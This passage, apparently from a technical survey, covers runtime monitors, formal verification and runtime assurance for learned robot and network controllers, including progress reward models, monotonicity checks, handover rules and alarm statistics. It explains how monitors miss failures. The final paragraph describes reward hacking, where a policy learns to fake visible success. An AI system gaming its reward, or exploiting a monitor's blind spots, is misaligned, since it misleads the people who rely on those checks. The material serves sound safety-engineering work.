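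Robometer, by contrast, follows reversals well but cannot track how many times the robot has already repeated an action. Flora, which grades partial outcomes, and the general-purpose model GPT-6.1 Sol do well on all three tests, so one model can have both abilities. GPT-6.1 Sol is explicitly prompted to keep credit for finished work and remove it if the work is reversed.

A video played backwards is an artificial kind of failure, and it closely resembles the reversed clips in Robometer's training. A real failure, such as dropping a cup, doesn't look like a success played backwards. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models and model configurations on 1,117 videos of real robots whose failures had occurred naturally. Annotators marked when each part of a task was achieved or lost, and the resulting reference curve fell at least once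 in more than half of the runs.

None of the models tracked drops in the robot's progress reliably. In a second-by-second check, Robometer's estimate fell at 26% of the real drops, and only 18% of the drops in its estimate were real. GPT-6.1 Sol, given the frames in order, had the best combination of the two rates. It caught 24% of the real drops, and 74% of the drops it reported were real. In one run, the robot knocked over a bookshelf. Five of the nine models plotted for that run lowered their estimates, but two ended with higher estimates than before the accident.

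Robometer caught more than half of the cases in which the robot made partial progress and then lost it. Models had more trouble detecting objects put in the wrong place, presumably because any model that does not check the placement against the instruction will count it as progress.

A monitor built on a learned progress model could also indicate progress when its camera is blocked. When the view contained no evidence about the task, most of the models that compared pairs of frames still indicated progress, and none of the models tested could signal that the view was insufficient.

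Judging a finished run is much easier than monitoring one live. When GPT-6.1 Sol or Flora scored attempts at the same task, the attempt with the highest final score was the most complete one at least three quarters of the time. A model can therefore be good enough to sort recordings and still be a poor live monitor.

### Better labels and better training data

One reply to the objection is to correct the labels before training. Zhao and colleagues' method relies on similar situations recurring at different times in different recordings. For each frame, it finds the most similar-looking frame in every other recording, discards poor matches and averages the time labels of the rest. Suppose a slip leaves a cloth wrinkled in a frame labelled 0.60. If the matches kept from three other recordings are labelled 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, the corrected label is 0.45.

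The method was applied to 150 recordings of a two-armed robot flattening and folding cloth. 98% of frames had a close match in another recording. At 13.4% of frames, the corrected label fell by more than 0.02 over the next 1.7 seconds or so, whereas raw time labels can never fall. The corrected labels still had a correlation of 0.98 with elapsed time.

That high correlation is partly built in, because the method only uses matches whose labels are within 0.3 of the original. If a nearly finished fold labeled 0.90 came undone, the corrected label could not go below 0.60, even if the robot had to start again. Averaging also removes only the timing errors that differ between recordings, so if every operator pauses at the same point, the pause still counts as progress. The 13.4% has not been checked against real setbacks because there was no independent measure of true progress. Zhao and colleagues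 used the labels to train a policy and saw a positive trend in its success rate. It is still unknown whether a monitor trained on them would catch more failures.

Another approach, supported by better evidence, is to train on failures as well as successes. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained versions of Robometer with and without failure data and tested them in unseen scenes, on both familiar and unfamiliar robots. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the final progress estimates ranked failed, partly successful and successful runs.

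| Training | VOC | Kendall's tau | Final estimate, successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Plus comparisons between videos | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Plus failed runs | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

With time labels alone, the model gave failed runs a final estimate almost as high as it gave successful ones. The full training doubled tau and quadrupled the gap between successes and failures, but VOC hardly changed. Comparing the three versions by VOC would therefore give an engineer no reason to prefer the one with full training.

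Before relying on a model, an engineer can repeat the standing-still check used when choosing a tracked quantity, giving the model the same frame repeatedly as if the robot had frozen halfway through the task. If the estimate keeps rising, the model is tracking elapsed time rather than progress. Playing a recording forwards and then backwards is almost as easy. The engineer still needs to test the model on recordings of real drops and stalls, with the time of each failure marked.

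### When progress really does reverse

Suppose a robot lifts a spoon, loses its grip, picks the spoon up again and puts it in the bowl. The run succeeds, but an accurate progress estimate should fall at the slip, because more work remains just after it than just before. A monitor that requires progress never to fall would correctly detect the slip but wrongly flag the run as a failure. Robometer's window rule has the same problem if the estimate stays low for a few readings.

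A robot may need to pull its gripper back to get a better hold. Liang, Lin and colleagues explain that a model that measures visual similarity to the finished task can score this retreat as lost progress. A model trained on time labels can score it as progress, whether or not it helps. A model that first writes out the remaining actions can score it correctly if its list includes the second grasp.

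The lateness check is less strict. Suppose an average run takes 200 steps and the robot is on schedule. A slip that delays it by 30 steps adds 0.15 to the lag, which stays below a threshold of 0.20. A slip that delays it by 60 steps adds 0.30 and raises the alarm. The threshold therefore limits how much time the robot can lose to retries. Polished demonstrations contain few retries, so a threshold based on them is likely to be too strict for a policy that often needs a second attempt. It would be better to base the threshold on successful runs of the policy itself.

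A step-by-step monitor could also allow temporary setbacks, as the multi-step Lyapunov condition does. It would accept a drop in the estimate if the estimate rose back above its earlier level within a set number of readings. This works only if the estimate recovers when the robot does and stays low otherwise.

Liu and colleagues tested this with runs that begin with the same error and then diverge. In some, the robot fixes the error. In others, it tries and fails, or carries on without trying. Robometer's estimate rose after 80% of successful repairs but fell after only 45% of failed ones. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 89% and 48%. Estimates that moved at random would rise or fall about half the time. Robometer's estimate also fell during only about half of the initial errors.

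These models thus recognise successful repairs much more reliably than failed ones. A monitor that waits for the estimate to recover would correctly allow most successful retries, but it could also allow many failed ones, because the estimate often rises while the spoon is still on the table. Limiting the number of attempts would help, since a program can count how often the gripper closes without checking whether the attempt worked.

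Some reversals should trigger an alarm even if the robot recovers quickly. A robot that drops a glass and picks up another may finish on schedule but leave broken glass on the floor. Neither the lag nor the final progress estimate would reveal the problem, so the monitor needs a separate check for dropped objects, such as a sensor that detects when the gripper is suddenly empty.

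## Checking that the action moves the right way when an input rises

A congestion controller decides how fast a computer sends data over a network. If packets start taking longer to arrive, a queue is probably growing along the route, and sending faster would lengthen it. An engineer might therefore require that the sending rate not rise when the measured delay rises and every other input stays the same. This is an action-direction property, which concerns how the policy responds to an input, whereas the earlier checks track a quantity over time.

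Let π(x) be the rate that the policy chooses when its inputs are x, and let x⁺ be the same inputs with the delay raised by at most ε. With a tolerance d, the property is

π(x⁺) ≤ π(x) + d

for every x in the operating range and every such rise. As *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* points out, a policy that ignored its inputs and always chose the same action would pass. The property is therefore useful only for a controller that already performs well.

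### Why one trace cannot settle it

The property compares two situations that differ only in delay. Suppose a log shows the delay rising from 40 to 45 milliseconds while the policy raises the rate from 20 to 25 megabits per second (Mbps). This would violate the property if nothing else had changed. If the throughput, the rate at which data gets through, also rose from 18 to 24 Mbps, the policy may have had a good reason to speed up, and the two situations neither confirm nor refute the property.

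A hyperproperty is a requirement that relates several runs of a system. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) distinguishes traces that come from the running system from traces that a monitor constructs by a given rule. Here, a monitor can construct the missing comparison by taking a logged state and raising the delay. As with certificates, this check can disprove the property with a single failure, but it cannot prove that the property holds, even if no failures are found.

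### Searching the log for rising delay

An engineer who has the log but not the policy can look for stretches in which the delay rises k times in a row, then check that the rate never rises within them. A larger k filters out noise. If the readings were independent noise around a constant level, the delay would rise at half of all steps, but only 1 in 24 stretches of four readings would contain three rises in a row. However, a larger k also leaves fewer stretches to check.

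In *Property-Driven Evaluation of RL-Controllers in Self-Driving Datacenters* (2022), Chakravarthy, Narodytska and colleagues used a version of this search to compare controllers that manage data-centre resources. They selected traces in which certain inputs only rose and calculated the percentage on which the controller's output kept to the required direction. They also widened each reading into an interval so that the score covered similar, unrecorded traces. Four controllers trained about a week apart had almost the same reward, between 131.5 and 132.1, but their monotonicity scores ranged from 86.1 to 94.1. A lower score does not show that a controller responded badly, because the inputs outside the chosen set could change freely.

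### Replaying logged states with one input raised

With access to the policy, the engineer can hold the other inputs still:

```
for each logged state:
    original = policy(state)
    altered = policy(state with delay raised by 5 ms)
    if altered > original + tolerance: count a wrong-way change
```

The table applies this to five successive states from an invented log. Rates and throughput are in Mbps.

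| State | Delay (ms) | Throughput | Rate chosen | Rate with delay 5 ms higher | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 18 | 20 | 19 | −1 |
| 2 | 45 | 24 | 25 | 24 | −1 |
| 3 | 50 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| 4 | 55 | 22 | 21 | 21.3 | +0.3 |
| 5 | 60 | 15 | 14 | 17 | +3 |

With a tolerance of 0.5, the replay finds one wrong-way change in five, at state 5.

A log search with k = 3 gives a different result. It finds two stretches, states 1 to 4 and states 2 to 5. The first fails because the rate rises from 20 to 25, and the second passes. But the failure was harmless. In the replay, raising only the delay at state 1 lowers the rate to 19, so the rise to 25 came from the higher throughput. The log search also misses the real fault at state 5, where the policy would speed up if the delay grew further.

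The replay needs only one extra evaluation of the policy per state, so it can also run live. But it tests only the rises that the engineer chooses, and a policy could respond correctly to an extra 5 ms but wrongly to an extra 2 ms. The replay also can't check what happens after the decision, because nobody knows how the network would have responded to the altered rate.

More seriously, the altered inputs may describe a state that never occurs. Pensieve, a learned controller that chooses the quality of streamed video, receives both the throughput and the download time of recent video segments. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues note in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (2021) that these inputs depend on each other. If an 8-megabit segment took 4 seconds to download, the throughput was 2 Mbps. An engineer who raises the throughput to 2.5 Mbps should also reduce the download time to 3.2 seconds,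 because otherwise the inputs would describe an impossible download.

When an input contains a history, the engineer also has to decide which kind of rise the property covers. Raising only the latest delay reading represents a sudden jump, while raising every reading represents a connection that has been slow for some time. A policy might reasonably respond differently to the two. If the altered state resembles nothing in the log, a wrong-way change in the action is a weak reason to reject the controller.

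### Proving the property over a range of states

A solver can search for violations among states that nobody has recorded. Eliyahu and colleagues did this with their tool whiRL, mostly for fixed conditions such as "packet loss is high and delay is low". For Aurora, a learned congestion controller, whiRL found a case where the policy kept its rate unchanged despite heavy packet loss. To cover several steps, whiRL links copies of the network together. For one property of Aurora, checking eight steps took hours, and checking nine exceeded the 24-hour limit.

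*Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026) also uses copies of the network, but to compare two possible inputs at the same moment. Its tool, diffRL, gives the first copy an unknown state x and the second copy the same state with one input shifted by up to ε. A solver then searches for an x and a permitted shift that make the two actions differ in the forbidden direction by at least a set amount.

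This is difficult for policies that choose from a list of actions, because the action each copy will choose is not known in advance. diffRL therefore splits the question into one query for each forbidden pair of actions, which adds no approximation. Pensieve chooses from six quality levels, from 240p to 1440p. If a fall of three or more levels counts as a violation, there are six forbidden pairs. One query checks whether the first copy could choose 1440p while the second, with a higher throughput, chooses 480p. If the solver proves that all six pairs are impossible, the property holds for every state in the range. If any pair is possible, the solver returns an example.

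An earlier paper, *Towards Verifying Monotonicity and Robustness Properties for Domain-Specific DRL Algorithms* (Zangooei, Arashloo and Boutaba, 2023), put the choice of action into a single query, which specialised neural-network solvers could not accept. A general-purpose solver took 0.87 seconds on a network with two layers of 32 units, but the time rose to hours as the layers got wider.

The 2026 study covers three controllers, with two action-direction properties for each:

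| Controller | What it sets | Change in input | The action must not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | video quality | throughput rises | fall |
| Pensieve | video quality | more video is waiting in the buffer | fall |
| CMARS | radio capacity for one group of users | other groups' demand rises | rise |
| CMARS | radio capacity for one group of users | signal quality falls | fall |
| Aurora | change in sending rate | share of packets acknowledged rises | switch from speeding up to slowing down |
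| Aurora | change in sending rate | delay falls | switch from speeding up to slowing down |

Aurora's delay property is the opening example in reverse. If a fall in delay never makes the policy switch from speeding up to slowing down, then a rise in delay never makes it switch from slowing down to speeding up.

The researchers set ε to 0.01 and gave each solver ten minutes per query. They also tested robustness, meaning that small changes to all the inputs together should not change the action much.

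For *Pensieve*, the solvers settled most queries when each input was limited to the middle 60% or 80% of its range, but many more queries timed out over the full range. Violations of the throughput property became less common during training, but a few remained in the final versions of the larger of two networks. Some queries proved safe earlier became unsafe after further training, so an engineer has to repeat the proof whenever the policy changes. The smaller network earned almost the same reward with about a quarter of the parameters and left about 45% fewer queries unsettled.

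The tolerance for Pensieve is wide enough that a policy would pass even if it lowered the quality by two levels whenever throughput rose slightly. Two such rises could lower the quality by four levels, because this check, like the step check on a tracked quantity, lets small permitted movements add up.

For *CMARS*, violations of both action-direction properties occurred in situations that seem to be rare in the training data. In one robustness violation, changing the inputs by 0.001 in a lightly loaded network raised the allocation from 3 units to 29, out of 30. Adding a layer to the neural network did not reliably make the policy safer, since with 15 actions the three-layer version had far more violations than the two-layer one. Gurobi, one of the three solvers, settled every query for the two-layer neural networks but ran out of time on some for the three-layer ones.

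For *Aurora*, all three solvers proved every property when each input was limited to 70% of its range. Over the full range, Gurobi found violations of every property, and the other two solvers ran out of time. Aurora has nine inputs here, so the proofs cover only about 4% of input combinations (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). The proofs are also for a network retrained with simpler units, because many solvers cannot handle the original ones.

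Aurora's network outputs the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5, and the controller draws its action from that distribution. A violation requires the mean to move from at least 0.25 (speeding up) to −0.25 or below (slowing down). At exactly those values, the paper's formula gives a 48% chance that the drawn actions switch from speeding up to slowing down, although the figure in its text is about 40%. Even two draws from the same state with a mean of 0.25 would switch in that direction 21% of the time. A replay test on such a policy should therefore compare means rather than drawn actions.

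No single solver was enough. On about 60% of the settled queries for the larger Pensieve network, only one of the two usable solvers reached an answer.

### Rewarding certified behaviour during training

When a solver finds a violation, the engineer still has to repair the policy. *Canopy* (2026) instead uses verification during training and rewards the policy for behaviour that the verifier can certify. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, describes the method and results. The method starts from Orca, a controller that adjusts the congestion window, which is the amount of data that can be in transit at once. A standard algorithm calculates a window, and Orca's neural network multiplies it by a factor between 1/4 and 4.

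They trained separate controllers for two properties:

- *Performance*: if recent queueing delays are all in the top quarter of their range, the window must not grow from one step to the next. If they are all in the bottom quarter, it must not shrink.
- *Robustness*: an error of up to 5% in the measured delay must not change the window by more than 1%.

The performance property, unlike an action-direction property, compares the new window with the previous one under a given level of delay, so a single trace can contain a clear violation, such as a window that grows after a series of high delays. The robustness property compares two possible inputs, so checking it requires an altered copy of the state.

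At each training step, the verifier divides the relevant range of delays into five slices and holds the other inputs at their observed values. For each slice, it calculates an interval that contains every possible output. The reward is the fraction of that interval that the property allows. For example, if the change in the window could range from −6 to +2 and must not be positive, the reward is 6/8, or 0.75. A pass-or-fail reward would provide much less information for training, since most early attempts would fail. In the main experiments, this reward made up a quarter of the total and Orca's usual reward made up the rest.

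Yang and colleagues then ran the controllers on 22 network traces and repeated the verification at every step with 50 slices, counting a step as certified only if all 50 passed. For the high-delay half of the performance property, the new controller was certified at 50% to 66% of steps, depending on trace type and buffer size. This was 2.2 to 3.6 times as often as Orca. The new controller was certified at 62% to 71% of steps for the low-delay half, and at 44% to 70% for robustness, where Orca was certified at under 5%. Because the verifier is conservative, an uncertified step does not necessarily violate the property.

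Ordinary training lowered Orca's verification score while raising its usual reward, so a better reward curve did not indicate better behaviour on this property.

The certified controller's 95th-percentile delays were also 7% to 38% lower than Orca's on links with small buffers and 29% to 78% lower on links with large ones. But on real-world traces with large buffers, it used 7.5% less of the available bandwidth. With random errors of up to 5% in the measured delay, Orca's bandwidth use fell by up to 18%, while that of the controller trained for robustness fell by at most 2%. Verification slowed training from 29.6 to 6.2 epochs per second.

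### What traces add to the proofs

A solver can find a violation without showing whether the controller will ever reach the state where it occurs. Eliyahu and colleagues had to allow for this in whiRL, where a simplified model of the network's behaviour can produce sequences of states that are impossible in practice. In the 2026 study, the solver can use any combination of past readings within the permitted range. A proof that there are no violations therefore covers unlikely combinations too, but if the solver finds a violation, an engineer needs traces to judge how much it matters.

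The most direct method is to replay the logged states and report the share in which the action changes the wrong way. A more thorough method uses a solver to check, for each logged state, every rise in delay up to ε with the other inputs fixed. Each check is usually fast because only one input varies. A fault that affects 2 of 10,000 logged states is probably less urgent than one that affects 2,000, unless those two states occurred during a network emergency. A rare fault can also matter if an attacker can manipulate the inputs to trigger it.

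The engineer should count runs as well as states, because neighbouring states in a run are similar. If none of 300 independent runs enters the violating region, the share of runs that enter it is below about 1% with 95% confidence. That bound applies only to the same policy under the same conditions.

Traces are also useful when the proof succeeds over only part of the range. For Aurora, a monitor could compare each of the nine inputs with the limits used in the 70% proof. The proof covers the current decision when all nine are within those limits. If at least one input is outside its limits at 30% of steps, the proof doesn't cover the decisions at those steps, and those are the states to replay first.

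## Acting on alarms and judging what the evidence supports

When the docking robot's distance rises from 5 to 5.5, a monitor with a tolerance of 0.3 raises an alarm. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) points out that a monitor detects faults but cannot intervene. The engineer therefore has to decide in advance what an alarm will trigger, and that decision depends on how often alarms are right and how much time they leave to respond.

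### From alarm to response

The usual responses have different requirements:

- *Logging* requires only storage and someone who reads the log. It does nothing for the present run, but it suits a new monitor whose error rates nobody knows yet.
- *Slowing down* requires a system that is safer at low speed. A docking robot is, but an aircraft close to its stall speed isn't. Slowing down also gives the monitor more readings before anything irreversible happens.
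- *Stopping* requires a state in which standing still is safe. A robot arm can usually lock its joints, but a drone can't switch off its motors in mid-air.
- *Handing over* requires a simpler controller that the engineers trust, and a state from which that controller can still recover. Astrobee's software did this on the space station when it switched to the baseline controller.
- *Retraining* requires recordings of the states that caused alarms, as in the repair of learned certificates. It helps only later runs, and the new policy needs a new evaluation.

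### Handing over in time

Runtime assurance means running an untrusted controller with a trusted backup ready to take over. A common rule keeps the untrusted controller in charge as long as its predicted next states are safe. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, give a counterexample with three states, A, B and a crash. From A, the backup would stay there, while the untrusted controller would move to B. The rule allows the move because B is safe, but from B both controllers lead to the crash. Looking further ahead doesn't solve the problem in general, because A could be separated from the crash by a longer chain of states that are themselves safe but from which the crash is unavoidable.

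The backup therefore has to take over while the system is still in a *recoverable set*, a set of safe states that the system never leaves once the backup is in control. The corrected rule allows the untrusted controller's action only if the next state is in this set. Every step then ends inside the set, whichever controller chose the action, so the system never crashes.

This rule can be too cautious. If the untrusted controller would have returned from B to A by itself, using it all the time would be safe, but the rule never lets it act because B lies outside the backup's recoverable set. Abate and colleagues relax the rule by letting the untrusted controller leave the set if it first submits a plan that leads back. The system simulates the plan and stores it. If the controller later fails to supply a valid new plan, the system carries out the stored one and then leaves the backup in charge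 permanently. This method needs an accurate model and enough computing power to simulate many steps ahead at every step.

Miller and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning to decide when to switch. They reward each use of the untrusted controller and penalize unsafe states heavily enough to outweigh any possible gain. With their settings, their formula gives a penalty of about 1,500 for a 400-step run in which each use earns 1. In simulations of vehicles following a leader, the learned switch stayed safe and often increased the use of the untrusted controller by more than 50%, while the common lookahead rules sometimes led to collisions. However, their safety proof covers only an optimal switching policy, which training a neural network does not guarantee.

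A monitor that needs several readings before it raises an alarm leaves less room for recovery. Suppose the docking robot approaches at 0.5 m/s and the backup can brake at 0.1 m/s². Braking takes 0.5²/(2 × 0.1) = 1.25 m. If raising the alarm and switching to the backup take a total of 3.5 seconds after a fault begins, the robot covers another 1.75 m before it starts to brake. The backup can prevent a collision only if the fault begins at least 3 m from the dock.

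That calculation assumes that the speed stays constant until the switch. If the fault makes the robot accelerate at 0.1 m/s², the robot covers about 2.4 m before the switch, reaches 0.85 m/s, and then needs another 3.6 m to stop. The required distance doubles to 6 m. The engineer should therefore calculate the distance for the worst plausible fault. A separate check should also trigger the handover at the edge of the recoverable set, whether or not the monitor has raised an alarm.

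### How many alarms are real

An operator usually wants to know whether a run is going to fail, so here a false alarm means an alarm on a run that would have succeeded. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 runs a day, 1% of them fail, and the monitor raises an alarm on 80% of the failing runs and 5% of the successful ones. That gives 8 correct alarms from the 10 failing runs and about 50 false ones from the other 990, so only about 14% of the alarms are correct.

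The proportion depends heavily on how common failures are. The table keeps the detection rate at 80%.

| Runs that fail | Successful runs with an alarm | Alarms per day | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 125 | 64% |
| 1% | 5% | 58 | 14% |
| 1% | 1% | 18 | 45% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9 | 89% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 51 | 1.6% |

Improving the policy from a 1% to a 0.1% failure rate makes the same monitor's alarms much less reliable. A test set with many failures also overstates how reliable the alarms will be when failures are rarer. In the test of Robometer, the learned progress model, 70 of the 100 runs failed, and about 86% of the alarms were correct. If the monitor had the same error rates in a fleet where 1% of runs fail, fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct.

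A second check on the flagged runs can filter out false alarms. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the monitor's, about 6.4 real alarms and 2.5 false ones remain each day, so 72% of the alarms are real. But the system then misses 3.6 failures a day instead of 2. Independence is a strong assumption, since two monitors that use the same position estimate will often be wrong on the same runs.

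The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the response to an alarm. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, use the example of an autonomous plane that must decide whether to abort its landing because of traffic on the ground. A needless second approach uses extra fuel and time, but this is far less serious than a collision. On a production line, fifty needless stops a day might lead the staff to switch the monitor off.

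### Error budgets over many runs

The betting monitors for random systems come with a mathematical limit on false alarms, but here an alarm counts as false if the certificate's condition held, whether or not the run went on to succeed. With the threshold of 20 that Giacobbe and colleagues use, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% per run, which still allows up to 50 false alarms on average over 1,000 runs.

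To limit the chance of *any* false alarm in 1,000 runs to 5%, the engineer can divide the 5% equally among the runs. Each run then gets δ = 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005, and the threshold, 1/δ, rises from 20 to 20,000. This works even if the runs are not independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances.

Raising the threshold 1,000-fold makes detection take only about 3.3 times as long, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the threshold, which rises from 3.0 to 9.9. For the robot on the hill that slips half the time, with a stake of 0.5, the typical delay increases from about 32 steps to 107. Covering a whole year of 365,000 runs would require a threshold of 7.3 million, which would increase the delay to about 171 steps.

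A delay of 107 steps may still be too long for a handover. One solution is to use several thresholds and reserve the strictest for the most expensive response. The robot could slow down when the wealth reaches 20, and a technician could take it out of service only at 20,000.

Faults that affect the whole fleet, such as a bad software update, may produce only weak evidence in each run. The monitor can detect them sooner by adding up the wealth of all 1,000 runs, counting runs that haven't started as 1 and finished runs at their final wealth. The total starts at 1,000 and cannot rise on average while the condition holds, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20,000 is at most 5%. A thousand runs that each reach 20 would trigger this alarm, even though none comes close to 20,000 alone.

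### What a clean record supports

If each run independently violates a property with probability p, then n runs contain no violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. After 300 clean runs, an engineer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit on the rate is close to 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

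Even with a limit of 1%, a fleet that makes 1,000 runs a day could have nearly ten violations every day. If one of the 300 runs had contained a violation, the limit would have been about 1.6%.

Violations that the monitor misses raise the limit further. If it misses one in five, 300 runs without an alarm only show that the violation rate is below about 1.25%.

The result also applies only to the policy and conditions tested. The count restarts from zero after retraining, and 300 runs with an empty gripper are weak evidence about runs with a heavy load. Marzari and colleagues warn that testing alone cannot rule out failures under rare conditions.

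Deliberately searching for failures is often more informative than doing the same number of ordinary runs. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, call this falsification and class it as weaker than verification, because it can find bugs but gives no guarantee when it finds none. The 3/n limit doesn't apply to such a search either, because the limit requires runs drawn from the conditions of actual use and the search picks unusual ones.

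### Passing without being tested

Suppose the docking robot must recover within two readings whenever its distance rises by more than 0.3. A run without such a rise passes vacuously. If all 300 runs pass but only 12 contain such a rise, only those 12 provide evidence about recovery. They show only that the failure rate among runs with such a rise is below about 22%.

An audit published in September 2026, *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, measures this problem in policies trained with temporal logic. In one task, a simulated character must cross a frozen lake to reach a goal while avoiding holes. If it steps on an activation square, it must visit a reset square afterwards. Two eight-move routes meet all the requirements. One visits the activation square and then the reset square, while the other avoids the activation square, so the reset requirement never applies.

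The audit separates these cases by checking whether each successful run would still pass if resetting were impossible. If it would, the reset requirement did not affect that run's result. The vacuity score is the share of successful runs that would still pass.

The training method affected the score even when the policies performed equally well. In the audit, 50 policies trained with a reward given only for satisfying the whole formula scored 0.24 higher on average than comparable policies. With a reward that also gave credit for partial progress, the average was 0.17 lower. In a taxi task, every learned policy avoided the situation that would have required a maintenance visit, so a perfect pass rate did not show whether the taxi would make the visit.

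These environments are small enough for exact calculation, and it is unclear how common the problem is in large robot policies. But the audit's recommended remedy, adding tests that force the triggering condition, works at any scale. For example, an engineer could push the docking robot backwards during some approaches and record whether it recovers.

Finding out whether a requirement influenced what the policy learned is harder. Weakening the requirement, retraining and comparing the two policies can mislead, as the audit proves, because a policy that always satisfies the stronger requirement is also optimal for the weaker one. Any difference between the policies may then be an accident of training. Across 173 published specifications, a requirement could be weakened in 4,526 places, but only 631 of these passed the audit's basic screening for a valid experiment.

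### Predicting violations from the policy's own values

Other runtime checks don't require the engineer to choose a quantity that should rise or fall. In *SMARLA*, an early example, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to predict safety violations from a policy's Q-values. A Q-value is an estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state.

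The method, also called SMARLA, treats states with nearly equal Q-values as the same. In a simulated highway task, this reduced 115,730 recorded states to 136 groups. At each step, SMARLA lists the groups the run has visited so far. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, uses this list to estimate the probability that the run will become unsafe. The forest was trained on 2,200 to 4,000 labelled runs per task, of which 215 to 279 were unsafe.

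Zolfagharian and colleagues compared three alarm rules. Each applies a 50% threshold to a different value, either the predicted probability, the upper end of its confidence interval, or the lower end. Using the upper end gives the earliest alarms but also the most false ones. The table shows the results of the upper-end rule on 1,000 new runs per task.

| Task | Unsafe runs caught | Alarms on safe runs | Alarms that were real | Average steps left before the violation |
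|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 99 of 99 | 11 | 90% | 104.5 |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 132 of 132 | 2 | 99% | 74.2 |
| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 47% | 3.1 |

The highway results are the most relevant to a difficult application, and they are much weaker. On average, the violation came about three steps after the alarm. The researchers let every run continue to its end, so the experiment doesn't show whether the car could still have avoided a collision. If only 1% of runs were unsafe, about one alarm in eight would be correct at the same error rates.

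SMARLA can detect dangerous patterns for which nobody has written a rule, but it needs recordings of failures and a policy that chooses from a fixed list of actions. The standard version also ignores the order in which a run visits states, so it can't distinguish an approach from a retreat through the same states. Its confidence interval measures disagreement among the trees, and adding trees would narrow the interval without any new evidence about failures. The interval therefore doesn't provide a guarantee comparable to a betting monitor's.

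### Blocking or correcting actions

A shield checks each action before the system carries it out and blocks any that could lead to a state from which safety is no longer possible. This removes the detection delay. In the example with states A, B and the crash, a shield would block the move from A to B.

To build a shield, engineers need a model of the system and must have a computer solve a game against a worst-case environment. Marzari and colleagues report that shields have so far worked mainly in small domains with discrete states and actions. A monotonicity monitor needs no such model, but it reacts only after the quantity it tracks has moved.

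REGUARD, the system in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, corrects actions without a formal model. It first searches for network conditions in which the learned controller does badly but an established hand-written method does well. The search uses this difference in performance, called regret, to avoid conditions such as a complete outage, in which every controller fails.

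In one scenario with a fast link and occasional packet loss, Sage, a learned congestion controller, achieved 94% less throughput than BBR, a standard method. Across the worst scenarios that REGUARD found, Sage fell short of the achievable performance by 64% on average, and Park, a learned load balancer, by 43%. Park sent 76% of jobs to one slow server while faster servers were idle, compared with 6% under normal workloads.

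REGUARD then compares the two controllers' decisions and derives simple rules for recognising risky states. When a rule matches for Sage, REGUARD changes the action by a small, limited amount to make the controller back off or push harder, depending on the rule. If no rule matches, REGUARD leaves the action unchanged. The first round of rules removed 79% to 85% of the performance gap in the worst scenarios for three controllers.

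The same study shows why retraining is not always the best response to a failure. The table gives Sage's remaining performance gap (lower is better).

| Protection for Sage | Normal conditions | Worst scenarios found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.009 | 0.288 |
| REGUARD, first round | 0.006 | 0.058 |
| Fine-tuning on one type of scenario | 0.078 | 0.201 |
| Fine-tuning on all types | 0.136 | 0.141 |
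| Retraining on increasingly hard scenarios | 0.148 | 0.155 |

Every form of retraining reduced the gap in the worst scenarios but made Sage at least eight times worse under normal conditions. Changing a network's weights affects its behaviour everywhere, whereas the rules apply only in the states they describe. The rules are also fast enough for live use. With REGUARD, Sage used about half of the 10 milliseconds available for each decision, up from 41% without it.

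REGUARD can't learn a correction for a situation in which all of its hand-written methods do badly, and its rules may not cover conditions that its search missed. The rules also use only the controller's current inputs, so they can miss a slow drift that those inputs don't reveal. A monitor of movement over time would complement these rules.

The comparison with a second controller also helps engineers investigate alarms. If a network's delay rose during a run, an engineer can replay the same conditions in an emulator with a standard controller. If the delay rises there too, the network is the more likely cause.

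### Failures that a falling curve can hide

A monotonicity check tracks only one quantity. A household robot carrying a cup to a table may reduce its distance to the table at every step while pushing a child out of the way. No choice of tolerance or window would reveal the push, because the distance still decreases as it should. The robot needs a separate limit on contact force.

Sensor faults can also produce a falling curve. Suppose the docking robot drifts away from the dock by 0.3 per reading while a fault lowers each successive reading by a further 0.5. The logged distance then falls by 0.2 per reading. A frozen sensor is easier to catch because its unchanging readings fail any check that requires a minimum decrease.

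Skurka and colleagues note that even the best possible monitor can get the risk wrong, because its observations are noisy. They build monitors that deliberately overestimate the risk, which is sensible if a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm. But their method relies on a model of the sensors' behavior, and a fault outside that model could still lead to a wrong estimate. A second sensor based on a different principle offers better protection, provided that the policy and the monitor don't both depend on the faulty one.

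A clean curve is also weak evidence if training rewarded the policy for producing it. Manganaris and colleagues name reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward in a way its designers did not intend, as one route to unsafe behaviour. If an engineer penalises every rise in straight-line distance to the goal, a robot that needs to go around a wall might learn to wait at the wall instead. If training rewards a learned progress estimate, the policy might find arm positions that look like success in the camera image.

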